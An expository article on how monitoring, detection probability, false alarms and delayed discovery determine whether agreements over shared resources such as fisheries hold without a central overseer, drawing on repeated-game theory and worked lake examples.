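# Monitoring and trust in shared-resource games without a central overseer

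## Shared resources, agreements and the missing overseer

A common-pool resource is one that many can use, where it is hard to exclude anyone and each unit taken leaves less for the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land and irrigation canals are the usual examples. A computing budget shared by several programs is another, as long as no administrator can cut one of them off. Users often agree to limit what they take. Whether the limit lasts depends partly on whether they would notice someone exceeding it, and often nobody can see what everyone does. Monitoring means gathering evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Researchers have studied it through game theory, fieldwork among fishers and irrigators, laboratory experiments and, more recently, simulations with artificial agents.

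Most resources in this literature renew themselves. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a resource's stock (the fish in a lake) from its flow (the fish the stock adds each season). Users harvest from the flow, but its size depends on the stock, so anyone who takes too much now reduces what everyone can take later.

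The best-known account of why users take too much from a shared resource is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). It imagines a pasture open to all and a herdsman who asks what one more animal is worth to him. He keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his part of the loss is only a fraction of −1. If ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 unit while doing 5 units of damage in all, the owner bears half a unit of the damage and gains half a unit overall, while the group as a whole loses 4. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so each adds another animal.

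In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) illustrates the problem with a two-player game, the "Hardin herder game". A meadow can feed a certain number of animals for a season, and two herders can each graze half that number or as many as they like. If both hold back, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze freely, each makes nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. Grazing freely is the better choice whatever the other herder does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so two herders who each choose what is best for themselves end up with 0 when they could each have had 10. Game theorists call any game with this payoff structure a prisoner's dilemma.

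Recognizing the trap is not enough to escape it. Perolat and colleagues point out that an agent that holds back alone gives up its own harvest and still suffers from everyone else's. The economist H. Scott Gordon made a similar point about fisheries in 1954, writing that a fisherman has no assurance that the fish he leaves today will be there for him tomorrow. *Reflections on the commons* reproduces the passage.

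The users need an agreement, meaning a shared understanding of who may take what, when, where or how. Such an agreement may or may not be enforced. In the standard game theory that *Reflections on the commons* summarises, a verbal promise is not binding unless the model explicitly includes a way to make it so. An agreement can still be self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for machines that cooperate with people and with each other, draws a related distinction between decentralised, informal institutions, such as norms, and centralised, formal ones, such as legal systems.

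Hardin favoured formal agreements. Where fences and private property were impossible, he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave taxes, parking meters and traffic fines as examples. These work because somebody can check whether people comply, as a traffic warden checks parked cars. In a large fishery, or among programs running on different machines, there may be nobody who can do this.

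### What an overseer would see

A partially observed Markov game is a formal description of agents that share a world and see only some of it. Perolat and colleagues used it to study simulated agents harvesting apples. In their definition, the world is always in some state, which in a fishery would include how many fish there are and where the fish and boats are. Each agent chooses an action, and the actions, together with some chance, determine the next state. Each agent also receives its own reward. "Markov" means that the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and actions, not on earlier history. The game is partially observed because each agent i sees only the part of state s given by an observation function, O(s, i), and has to act on that part alone.

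The observation function in this definition covers the state but not the other agents' actions. An agent can therefore learn what the others did only from the effects of their actions on the part of the world it can see. An effect that an agent observes in place of the action itself, such as the stock left in the lake, is called a signal. A signal is public if all parties see it alike, and private if only one party does.

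Sometimes the missing information exists but is spread among the agents. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) models a water system in which each agent has only a local view, and all the local views together make up the full state. The agents could assemble the full state by reporting truthfully to one another, but an agent that had drawn too much water would have a reason to misreport.

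An overseer is a party that sees every agent's actions and the full state of the resource. An arrangement is decentralised if it has no overseer. An overseer does not need the power to punish, so an organisation that tracked every boat by satellite and published the tracks would be an overseer even if it could not fine anyone.

A breach has consequences for the offender only if the others observe it, attribute it to someone, and respond. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Suppose a lake holds fewer fish in spring than its users expected. Either overfishing or a cold winter could explain the shortfall, and the users may never learn whether a breach occurred. If they can rule out the weather, they know that someone overfished, but with three or more users they still do not know who. With only two, the one who complied knows that the other overfished but may be unable to prove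 it to anyone else. Even a user with a photograph of a neighbour's nets may have no way to respond except by overfishing too.

An overseer would observe what happens, attribute actions to agents, and give everyone a single version of events. Without an overseer, two honest agents with different views of the lake can disagree about whether anybody broke the agreement, and one agent's response to a perceived breach may look to the other like the original offence.

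When players see a bad result but cannot tell who caused it, they may be unable to deter shirking without losses to the group. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lecture notes by the economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024), shows this with a game between two business partners. Each partner either works or shirks, and both then see one shared result, good or bad. Shirking makes a bad result more likely, by the same amount whichever partner shirks. A bad result is therefore equally strong evidence against both, and they can deter shirking only with penalties that destroy value for the pair. If each partner's effort produces a separate signal, the one with the bad signal can compensate the other, and the pair loses nothing in total.

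People do manage these steps without an overseer. Ostrom described the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites and then move one site along each day. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and see whether another boat is there out of turn, and whose it is. The other fishers back up the rightful user because they want the same protection on their own good days. They have settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse. But Ostrom warned that monitoring may break down when herders write and police their own contract.

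### Two agents and one lake

Take two agents, A and B, that fish one lake season after season under an agreement that caps each one's catch. Their earnings in a season, with A's first, are:

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agreement collapses, both agents fish as they please and each earns 1. This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 1 more by cheating than by complying, whatever the other does, but the pair earns 6 if both comply, 4 if one cheats and 2 if the agreement collapses.

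The example simplifies the Markov game by using the same table every season, as if the lake recovered completely each winter, whereas a real lake would carry some of the damage forward. Game theorists call a game that starts over each time a repeated game. The numbers are best read as averages over good and bad seasons. If they were exact, an agent that complied and earned 0 would know at once that the other had cheated, and there would be no monitoring problem. Wolitzky also reads the entries in payoff tables as expected payoffs, while the payoff a player actually receives depends only on its own action and the signal.

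It now matters how much the agents care about later seasons. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next season's payoff relative to this season's. With δ = 0.9, earning 10 next season is worth as much as earning 9 now, and earning 10 the season after is worth 8.1. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next season.

For a benchmark, suppose that each agent sees exactly what the other does, so that both have an overseer's view. Both comply until someone cheats, and after that both fish freely for good. An agent that always complies can expect

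3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats now gets 4 this season and 1 in every season afterwards:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, and therefore

**δ ≥ 1/3.**

At δ = 0.5 the agreement is worth 6 to an agent and cheating is worth 5, so the agreement holds. At δ = 0.2 the agreement is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 4.25, so the agreement fails. Postponing the breach changes nothing, since an agent faces the same comparison in every season in which the agreement still stands. The threat to fish freely after a breach is also credible, because once the other agent fishes freely, an agent that returned to restraint alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

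Permanent collapse after a single breach is drastic, but no milder response would let less patient agents keep the agreement. An agent can always get at least 1 a season by fishing freely, so nothing the other does on this lake can leave a cheater with less. One third is therefore the lowest discount factor at which the two can sustain equal restraint, even with perfect observation.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose each agent earns R under the agreement, T if it alone cheats and P after a collapse. The agreement holds if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is 1/11 in the herder game, far lower than on the lake, because the gain from cheating is the same but a collapse lowers each herder's earnings by 10 a season instead of 2. The formula does not include what an agent earns when it complies and the other cheats. Those earnings become important when an agent lacks trust,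 the belief that another party will keep an agreement.

The benchmark also depends on the game having no known end. If both agents know which season is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Both therefore expect a collapse in that season whatever they do, so they have no reason to comply in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season back to the first.

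### The folk theorem

The lake is one instance of a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published it. If the same players meet repeatedly with no known last meeting, and they care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any division of the gains from cooperation that leaves each of them better off than a breakdown would. Nobody has to force them, because each expects to lose more from the others' response to a breach than they would gain from it. James Friedman proved a version of the theorem in 1971 that uses the same threat as on the lake, which is that after any breach the players return for good to what they would do without an agreement. Manea (2016) gives this version and its proof in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*.

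The result covers lopsided agreements as well as fair ones. On the lake, the agents could alternate between a season when both hold back and a season when only B does. A would average about 3.5 and B about 1.5. If both were patient enough, B would still accept this, since a collapse would leave B with 1. The theorem shows that such agreements can last, but it doesn't predict which one the agents will reach, or whether they will reach any.

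In its basic form the theorem also assumes that the players see each other's actions. In Manea's definition of the game, players at each date "observe all past actions". The proof relies on this, since players cannot return to free fishing after a breach they never learn about. Economists have extended the theorem to games in which players see only noisy signals, under conditions on what those signals reveal. But as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Topics in Repeated Games*, the folk theorem keeps the quality of monitoring fixed and lets δ approach 1. That leaves open how much cooperation a given degree of patience can support with a given quality of information. On the lake, an agent with δ just above 1/3 barely prefers to cooperate, so even a small chance that a breach goes unnoticed makes cheating worthwhile.

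## How the chance of being caught decides whether an agreement holds

The amount of undetected cheating an agreement can survive depends on the signal the agents act on. Suppose neither agent on the lake sees the other's catch, but both see the same count of fish at the end of each season and treat a count below some agreed level as an alarm. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a breach in one season raises an alarm. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance of an alarm in a season in which both complied. Perfect observation means p = 1 and f = 0. The lake and the figures below are illustrations and don't describe any real fishery.

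### Missed breaches and false alarms

Take the harshest rule first: after any alarm, both agents fish freely for good. Since each earns 1 a season even after a collapse, it is simplest to count only what they earn above that. Complying then brings 2 a season, and cheating alone brings 3. Let V be the value of the agreement to an agent that complies. The agent gets 2 this season, and with probability 1 − f there is no alarm and it faces the same prospect next season:

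V = 2 + δ(1 − f)V, so V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Cheating for one season gains 1 and raises the chance of an alarm from f to p. The added risk costs the cheater δ(p − f)V, so it complies if δ(p − f)V ≥ 1. Putting in the value of V gives 2δ(p − f) ≥ 1 − δ(1 − f), and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p − 3f).**

An agent that plans to cheat every season until an alarm goes off faces the same condition. Wolitzky derives the condition, in different notation, for his two business partners, whose payoffs are each 1 lower than those in the lake example.

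| p | f | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | none |

An agreement can survive even if nine in ten breaches go unnoticed, provided that the agents are patient and there are no false alarms. A cheater gains 1 immediately but has a one-in-ten chance of losing all the future benefits of the agreement, and for a patient agent a tenth of those benefits is worth more than 1.

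False alarms shorten the life of an agreement that everyone is keeping, so a cheater has less to lose. Once 3f ≥ 2p, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 or more, and no degree of patience is enough to sustain the agreement. On the lake, therefore, an alarm has to be more than 1.5 times as likely after a breach as after a season of compliance. This ratio depends on the payoffs. In the herder game, where a collapse lowers each side's payoff by 10 a season, the same derivation gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + 10p − 11f), so the ratio only has to exceed 1.1.

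Permanent collapse is also wasteful. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, two agents who never cheat keep their agreement for an average of ten seasons before a false alarm ends it. At δ = 0.9, each earns a discounted average of about 2.05 a season. At δ = 0.99, that average is only 1.18, because more patient agents give more weight to the long period after the collapse.

Wolitzky describes a more forgiving rule. After an alarm, the agents draw lots that both can see and abandon the agreement with a probability just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the example, this probability is about 16% at δ = 0.9 and 1.4% at δ = 0.99. Average earnings rise to 3 − f/(p − f), or 2.75, at both levels of patience. Patient agents can punish less often but lose more from each collapse, and the two effects cancel. No other rule under which both agents always respond alike yields higher average earnings. A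 temporary collapse of the right length works equally well. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a self-policing cartel that relies on temporary punishments.

### Late discovery

Now suppose that every breach comes to light and there are no false alarms, but the news takes time. Perhaps the agents exchange their landing records only every few years. If discovery comes after k seasons of cheating, a cheater has no reason to stop early, since the first breach has already doomed the agreement. It earns 3 above the collapse level in each of the k seasons and nothing extra after that, a total of 3(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Complying is worth 2/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ^k), or

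**δ^k ≥ 1/3.**

With k = 1, this is the earlier benchmark. The agreement holds with a lag of up to 10 seasons at δ = 0.9, but only up to 3 at δ = 0.7. The margin can be thin. At δ = 0.9, an agent that complies can expect a total payoff of 30, compared with 29.5 for one that cheats for ten seasons before discovery and 30.6 for one that cheats for eleven.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, reach the same kind of condition for repeated games in general. Suppose news of a season may arrive up to two seasons late. The players can treat seasons 1, 4, 7 and so on as one agreement, seasons 2, 5, 8 and so on as a second, and seasons 3, 6, 9 and so on as a third, and base their conduct in each only on its own earlier seasons. By the time season 4 begins, everyone knows what happened in season 1. Each series is then a repeated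 game without a lag, but with δ³ in place of δ. Players can therefore sustain with late news whatever sufficiently patient players can sustain with prompt news, if they are more patient still.

That argument needs a known limit on the delay. Fudenberg and colleagues extend it to delays of any length, and to news that occasionally never arrives, but only if either there are two players and the news that arrives is almost perfectly accurate, or the players can send each other messages. They also assume that each piece of news includes the date of the action it reports, but a fisher who finds an illegal net in the mud may not know whether someone used it last year or before the agreement began.

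An uncertain delay before discovery can deter cheating better than a fixed delay of the same average length. If cheating has a one in ten chance of being discovered each season, a persistent cheater lasts ten seasons on average, and the agreement holds when δ is at least 0.83. If discovery always comes after exactly ten seasons, δ must be at least about 0.90. Under random checks, some cheaters lose the agreement in the first season or two, when the loss is greatest. Others last twenty or thirty seasons, but a cheater who discounts the future gives those extra seasons little weight when deciding whether to cheat. Random spot checks can therefore deter cheating better than a full audit every ten seasons, if somebody is willing to carry them out.

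If the lake did not recover each winter, the delay in detection would matter more than it does in these figures, because few fish may be left to protect after ten seasons of undetected overfishing.

### Reading a noisy lake

In practice, p and f depend on the data and on how the agents choose to interpret them. Suppose that when both agents comply, weather and disease make the end-of-season count vary around a known average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. When one agent cheats, the count falls by 5 on average, which is half the standard deviation.

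Say the agents will accept a false alarm in 5% of seasons. They must then set the alarm at about 16 below the average count. An agent that cheats moves the whole distribution down by 5, and this raises the chance of an alarm only to 13%. The agents can move the alarm level, but a level that catches more breaches also produces more false alarms:

| Alarm when the count is below average by | f | p | Lowest δ | Highest average earnings with the forgiving rule |
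|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3 | 1% | 3% | 0.96 | 2.58 |
| 16.4 | 5% | 13% | 0.91 | 2.34 |
| 8.4 | 20% | 37% | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| 2.5 | 40% | 60% | none | – |

A more sensitive alarm lets somewhat less patient agents keep the agreement, until the false-alarm rate reaches about 14%. At that setting the required δ is at its lowest, just under 0.88. Agents patient enough to keep the agreement under several settings earn more with an alarm that rarely goes off and a heavier penalty when it does. The economist David Pearce explained in 1992, in a passage reproduced in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), that punishing a wider range of results more mildly generally loses efficiency, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. For example, a count 25 below average is real evidence of overfishing, but a count 3 below average is almost none.

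Agents are more likely to catch a persistent cheater if they wait for more data. If they average the counts over ten seasons, the random variation in the average shrinks by a factor of √10, to about 3.2, while the effect of steady cheating stays at 5. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, they catch the cheater 47% of the time using ten seasons of data and 80% of the time using twenty-five. These rates are per review, so two agents who comply can expect a false alarm once in 200 seasons if they review every ten seasons, and once in 20 if they review every season.

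But the slower test also has drawbacks. Under the rule of permanent collapse, δ must be at least 0.94 to deter an agent from cheating through a whole ten-season review, compared with 0.91 for the annual test, because the punishment comes later. The review also does little to deter occasional cheating. An agent that cheats in one season of the ten lowers the average by half a unit and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 7%. Wolitzky puts the longest useful review at roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods, which is 10 seasons at δ = 0.9 and 25 at δ = 0.96. Even in a review of that length, an agent's conduct in a single period seldom changes the result.

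Faster information can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: lowering the interest rate (which makes players more patient), shortening the time between decisions, and reporting accumulated information sooner. The three are equivalent when players observe each other perfectly. When they don't, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes narrow it if the interest rate is already low. Quick reports each contain little information and are unreliable, so players who respond to every report punish one another by mistake too often.

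How much harm this does depends on the kind of evidence. Wolitzky gives an example, based on the same paper, where the evidence is occasional reports of misconduct, such as a sighting of a boat in closed waters. These reports arrive at rate μ if someone is cheating and, by mistake, at a lower rate β if nobody is. Cooperation can survive even if the players check and respond at very short intervals, as long as 2μ − 3β is greater than the rate at which they discount the future. This is the lake's condition with rates in place of probabilities. If the occasional reports are of good conduct instead, there will almost certainly be no report over a short interval whether or not anyone cheats. The lack of a report is therefore no evidence of a breach, and punishing players when a good report arrives would make no sense. At short enough intervals cooperation fails, however patient the players are,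 at least when both respond alike. It also fails if the signal is a noisy measurement, like the fish count, that gets noisier as the intervals get shorter.

A more general result gives the exchange rate between patience and evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measure how detectable a breach is by comparing the probability of each possible signal with and without the breach. They take the difference, divide it by the probability under compliance, square the result, and average over the signals that compliance would produce. In any equilibrium, they prove,

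gain from cheating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

The other players can punish a cheater only by making its later earnings depend on the signals, so payoffs must vary over the course of play. If detectability is very small relative to 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, the players can do little better than they would by ignoring the future.

For the fish count, detectability is about 0.28. If natural variation doubled, to a standard deviation of 20, detectability would fall to about 0.06, and the agents' δ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.975 to keep the bound the same. The bound holds however the players divide up the information, even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises each player privately.

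### Can a harsher penalty make up for weak detection?

A larger penalty ought to make up for a lower chance of being caught. The argument goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates that, as a first approximation, a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs little, a government might seem to do best with rare convictions and enormous penalties.

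The argument partly holds for the lake. The deterrent to cheating is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows, so a more valuable agreement can survive with weaker monitoring. With a detection probability p of 0.1 and no false alarms, the lake's agreement needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.83, while the herders' needs only 0.5 because they lose five times as much if their agreement collapses.

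The users of a lake can't choose their penalties as freely as a government can, though. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the literature on regulators, tax auditors and police, who have the power of the state behind them. Without that power, the worst the agents can do to each other is end the agreement. At δ = 0.8, the future of the agreement is worth 8 to an agent. A one in ten chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the 1 that cheating brings. The penalty would have to be at least 10 to deter this agent, but the agent has only 8 to lose.

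A fine doesn't remove this limit. If the agents had a separate signal of each agent's conduct, they could agree that whoever set off an alarm would pay the other 1/(p − f), the smallest sum that makes cheating unprofitable. With p = 0.1 and f = 0, that sum is 10. But the agent with δ = 0.8 would lose only 8 if the agreement collapsed, so it would refuse to pay. Enforcing a fine larger than that loss requires something else the offender could lose outside the lake agreement, such as a deposit paid in advance or other dealings it wants to keep.

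An agent that ends the agreement to punish a cheater also loses 2 a season, as does the cheater. Both would gain by returning to restraint together, though neither would do so alone. If a cheater expects its partner to agree to a fresh start after a season or two, the threat of permanent collapse will not deter it. A penalty that is the same for every breach also gives a cheater no reason to cheat only a little.

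False alarms set another limit. If the rule works, nobody cheats, and every penalty falls on agents who complied. Both agents in the model can work this out, but they must still carry out the penalty, because otherwise nothing would deter cheating. (The model leaves out anything an agent might learn from an alarm about its partner's character.) Cheating gains an agent 1 and raises its chance of being penalized by p − f, so the penalty must be at least 1/(p − f) to deter it. An innocent agent is penalized with probability f and therefore expects to lose at least f/(p − f) each season.

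With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 a season. With the annual fish count and a 5% false-alarm rate, it is about 0.66, a third of what the agreement is worth. When 3f = 2p, the loss is 2, which cancels the agreement's entire value. A harsher penalty imposed less often results in the same loss. Fines between the agents would avoid most of the waste, but a count of the fish left in the lake doesn't show which agent should pay.

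## When everyone sees only the state of the resource

In the cartel that Green and Porter modelled, firms watch the market price as fishers watch the fish count. Each firm agrees to sell less than it would like so that the price stays high. The firms can't see one another's sales, but they all see the price. If it drops, a member may have sold more than its share, or customers may have bought less. The firms therefore follow a trigger strategy. They hold back as long as the price stays above an agreed level. When it falls below that level, they all sell as much as they like for a fixed number of periods, then return to holding back.

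Two agents sharing a lake can do the same with the count. Because they both see the same count, they start and stop punishing in the same season, which would be harder if each had its own reading.

### The cost of a temporary punishment

Suppose that after an alarm both agents fish freely for L seasons, ignore the count in the meantime, and then start afresh. Let V again be what the agreement is worth to an agent that complies, over and above what it would earn after a permanent collapse. The agent gets 2 this season. With probability 1 − f the agreement continues next season, and with probability f it resumes L seasons later than that:

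V = 2 + δ(1 − f)V + δf·δ^L·V.

Cheating once gains 1 and raises the chance of an alarm by p − f. An alarm delays the agreement by L seasons, which costs the cheater δ(1 − δ^L)V. Complying is therefore at least as good when δ(p − f)(1 − δ^L)V ≥ 1. Putting in the value of V and simplifying gives

**δ + δ² + … + δ^L ≥ 1/(2p − 3f).**

The left side is the number of punishment seasons, each discounted back to the season in which the agent decides whether to cheat. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the right side is 1.43. At δ = 0.9, one season of punishment contributes only 0.9, so the agent still gains by cheating. Two seasons contribute 1.71, which is enough to sustain the agreement. Less patient agents need longer punishments, lasting three seasons at δ = 0.7 and six at δ = 0.6. If δ is below about 0.59, even a permanent collapse does not deter cheating.

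Longer punishments than necessary are expensive. At δ = 0.9, agents who never cheat earn the following:

| Response to an alarm | Average earnings a season |
|---|---|
| None needed (perfect observation) | 3.00 |
| Two seasons of free fishing | 2.71 |
| Five seasons | 2.46 |
| Ten seasons | 2.26 |
| Permanent collapse | 2.05 |

Under the two-season rule, the agents earn within 0.04 of the 2.75 they could earn by drawing lots. The difference arises because punishments last a whole number of seasons, and two is slightly more than the agents need.

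Under the two-season rule, agents who always comply still spend about two seasons in every twelve fishing freely. Weather sets off the alarm each time, but the agents have to respond anyway to keep the threat of free fishing credible. Anyone reading the lake's catch records would see restraint break down repeatedly and might conclude that the agreement was failing, although in the model the agreement depends on those breakdowns.

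The agents can also reduce their losses by agreeing to a looser limit. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) shows that a cartel that chooses its trigger price and punishment length optimally should generally produce more than the amount that would maximise its members' joint profit. For example, suppose two agents share a fishery, and each earns 12 minus the total catch for every unit it catches. Their joint earnings are highest when each catches 3 and earns 18, but either could then gain up to 2.25 by cheating. If they raise the limit to 3.2, each earns 17.92 and could gain at most 1.44 by cheating. The looser limit reduces their earnings by less than half a percent and the gain from cheating by more than a third, so a lighter punishment may be enough.

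In Porter's model, the best total output never falls when demand becomes noisier or more firms join, and with very many firms it reaches the level they would choose without any agreement. The same reasoning suggests that users of a lake with unreliable fish counts should not aim for the strictest limit justified on biological grounds.

### Judging a group by its total

Punishing everyone is wasteful, but the users may have no choice if they can see only a total. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied this problem for people who work together and divide what they produce. Border's lecture notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out its two main restrictions. Each member's pay can depend only on total output, and the payments must add up to exactly that output.

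Suppose three fishers share a stock. Each one who holds back gives up 2 and adds 3 to the stock's later value, so the group gains 1. If one cheats, the shared value falls by 3, and the others can't tell who did it. Holding back is therefore worthwhile for every fisher only if each one's share falls by at least 2 when the total falls by 3. The three shares must then fall by at least 6 in total, but there is only 3 less to divide, so at least another 3 has to leave the group.

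Holmstrom concludes that a team needs a principal, an outsider who can run a payment scheme that does not balance and collect the surplus penalty when output is low. The principal is not an overseer, because it needs to see only total output. However, it would profit from any shortfall and might not be eager to prevent one. Users without an outsider can get the same effect by wasting the penalty money, as the two agents on the lake do whenever they punish each other.

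A group can keep the money from penalties among its members if they dislike risk. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) analyses a "massacre" contract, which penalises all members but one when output is low. If a lottery picks the member who escapes and receives the others' penalties, the payments balance. Members who fear a large loss more than they value an equally large windfall will still want to avoid the lottery. Rasmusen finds that, for risk-averse teams, this contract can produce efficient effort in more circumstances than any other contract that balances. The fishers would need enough wealth to pay the penalty, and would have to accept that most of those who pay are innocent and that the cheater may win the lottery.

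Better information about who is responsible removes the need for waste. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem holds even for players who never see each other's actions, provided there are ways of playing the game from which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by another.

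The condition fails on a lake with a single count, because the count falls equally whether A or B takes a fish. Giving A a larger boat wouldn't help, since A could still overfish by the same amount as B. Suppose instead that the agents count the northern and southern halves separately, and that A fishes mostly in the north and B mostly in the south. If A overfishes, the northern count falls by 4 on average and the southern by 1. If B overfishes, the figures are reversed. A low northern count is therefore more likely if A overfished than if B did, so the agents can respond differently to a low count in each half. A low northern count still doesn't prove that A overfished, since disease may have killed fish there.

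After a low northern count, A could catch somewhat less for a few seasons while B catches somewhat more. A then has a reason not to overfish, and most of the catch it gives up goes to B instead of being lost. After a low southern count, the roles reverse. Honest agents will sometimes have to catch less because bad weather lowered a count, but over a long period the transfers roughly cancel. The agents need a second measurement that depends on their conduct in different proportions, but they never have to establish who committed a particular breach.

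### Opening the results less often

Even with a single count, the agents may waste less by checking it less often. This idea underlies the finding by Pearce and colleagues that faster reports can make cooperation harder.

Suppose a sealed instrument records whether each season's count sets off an alarm, and the agents open it every second season. They punish only if it shows an alarm in both seasons. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, two agents who comply throughout have a 1% chance of being punished (0.1 × 0.1), and cheating in one of the two seasons raises the chance to 5%. The punishment must be much heavier than before because it is so rare. But the same threat now deters cheating in both seasons, and the agents lose an expected 0.25 once every two seasons instead of every season. At δ = 0.99, average earnings rise from 2.75 to 2.87.

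The instrument has to stay sealed until the end of the second season. If the agents learned after the first season that there had been no alarm, they would know that no punishment could follow the second, and both would cheat. As long as they don't know the first result, each has to consider that one more alarm could trigger the punishment.

This works only for patient agents. At δ = 0.9, the punishment would have to lower each agent's payoff by about 31, while an agreement without any false alarms is worth only 20. Even at δ = 0.99, the agents cannot extend the same rule to three seasons, because the punishment would then have to lower each agent's payoff by about 258, and the agreement is worth at most 200. Sealing the record also prevents the agents from noticing a natural decline in the stock.

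### A fishery that remembers

*Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006; published in a journal in 2008) models a fishery where, as in real ones, overfishing this year leaves fewer fish next year. Everyone sees the exact stock at the start and end of each season, but nobody sees another user's harvest. The model has at least three users, because with two, each could subtract its own harvest from the total and learn the other's. The remaining fish grow at a known rate that depends on the stock, with no randomness. Users can therefore detect any overfishing from a lower stock than planned, but they can't tell who did it.

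Fish sell at a fixed price, but each one costs more to catch as fish become scarce. Below a certain stock, fishing loses money. The efficient plan is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water each season and share the rest equally. If the stock is below that amount, nobody fishes until it has recovered.

After a breach, all the users deliberately overfish for one season, until every one of them is making a loss. They then return to the efficient plan. If the total harvest in the punishment season is not the prescribed one, the punishment starts again. Tarui and colleagues set its size so that each user's loss exactly cancels the present value of the cooperation that follows:

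loss in the punishment season = δ × value of resumed cooperation.

When the punishment starts, each user's future earnings are therefore worth zero in total. No punishment could be harsher, because a user can always stay ashore and earn zero. Users accept the loss because refusing would only postpone the recovery.

Tarui and colleagues prove that this arrangement sustains the efficient plan when two main conditions hold, along with a technical one that ensures there is a single best stock to leave. First, a user's share of future cooperation must be worth at least as much as the most it could earn by cheating once, even on a lake that nobody has yet fished. Cheating is most tempting there, so users who comply at that stock will comply at every lower one. Second, the other users must harvest enough in the punishment season that anyone who departs from the plan makes no profit. Otherwise the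 punishment would be too weak.

One of their numerical examples has four users and a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. With δ = 0.9, fishing stops being profitable when the stock falls to 20, and the efficient plan keeps the stock at 51.3. Working through the example shows that the gain from complying rather than breaching can be small. On the untouched lake, complying is worth about 1.36 to each user, in the model's units of profit, and the best single breach earns about 1.34. Once the stock has settled at its managed level, complying is worth about 1.02 and the best single breach earns about 0.81.

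The punishment is severe. A user who cheats as profitably as possible on the untouched lake leaves about 14 units of fish, which grow to about 20 by the next season. All four users then fish the stock down to about 2, each at a loss. The punishment ends after that one season, but nobody fishes for the next nine, so forgiveness has no effect on the users' income until fishing resumes.

Adding users can help sustain cooperation. In another example, with faster-growing fish and δ = 0.9, the second condition fails for three users but holds for four, because the others' combined harvest is then large enough to make disobedience during the punishment unprofitable. But adding users also shrinks each user's share of the gains from cooperation, which makes the original breach more tempting. In the paper's main example, this effect outweighs the first once there are four or more users, so adding more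 makes cooperation harder. In a laboratory experiment that the paper cites, groups of three, an intermediate size, were also the most cooperative. Faster fish growth has a drawback too, because a user who disobeys during the punishment can gain more when the stock rebounds quickly.

When the second condition fails, cooperation may survive with a milder punishment. If the worst credible future is worth w instead of zero, complying must be worth at least the gain from cheating plus δw. Cooperation would then require more patient players or a smaller gain from cheating.

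Tarui and colleagues argue that the punishment in their model is also harder for users to negotiate away than a permanent collapse. The users do worse than necessary for only one season, then follow the most profitable path from whatever stock is left. Tarui and colleagues think that people angry about a recent breach would probably bear that season's loss, but doubt that they would go as far as the model requires. That doubt seems justified in the example above, where the users could save most of the remaining fish by agreeing to skip the punishment.

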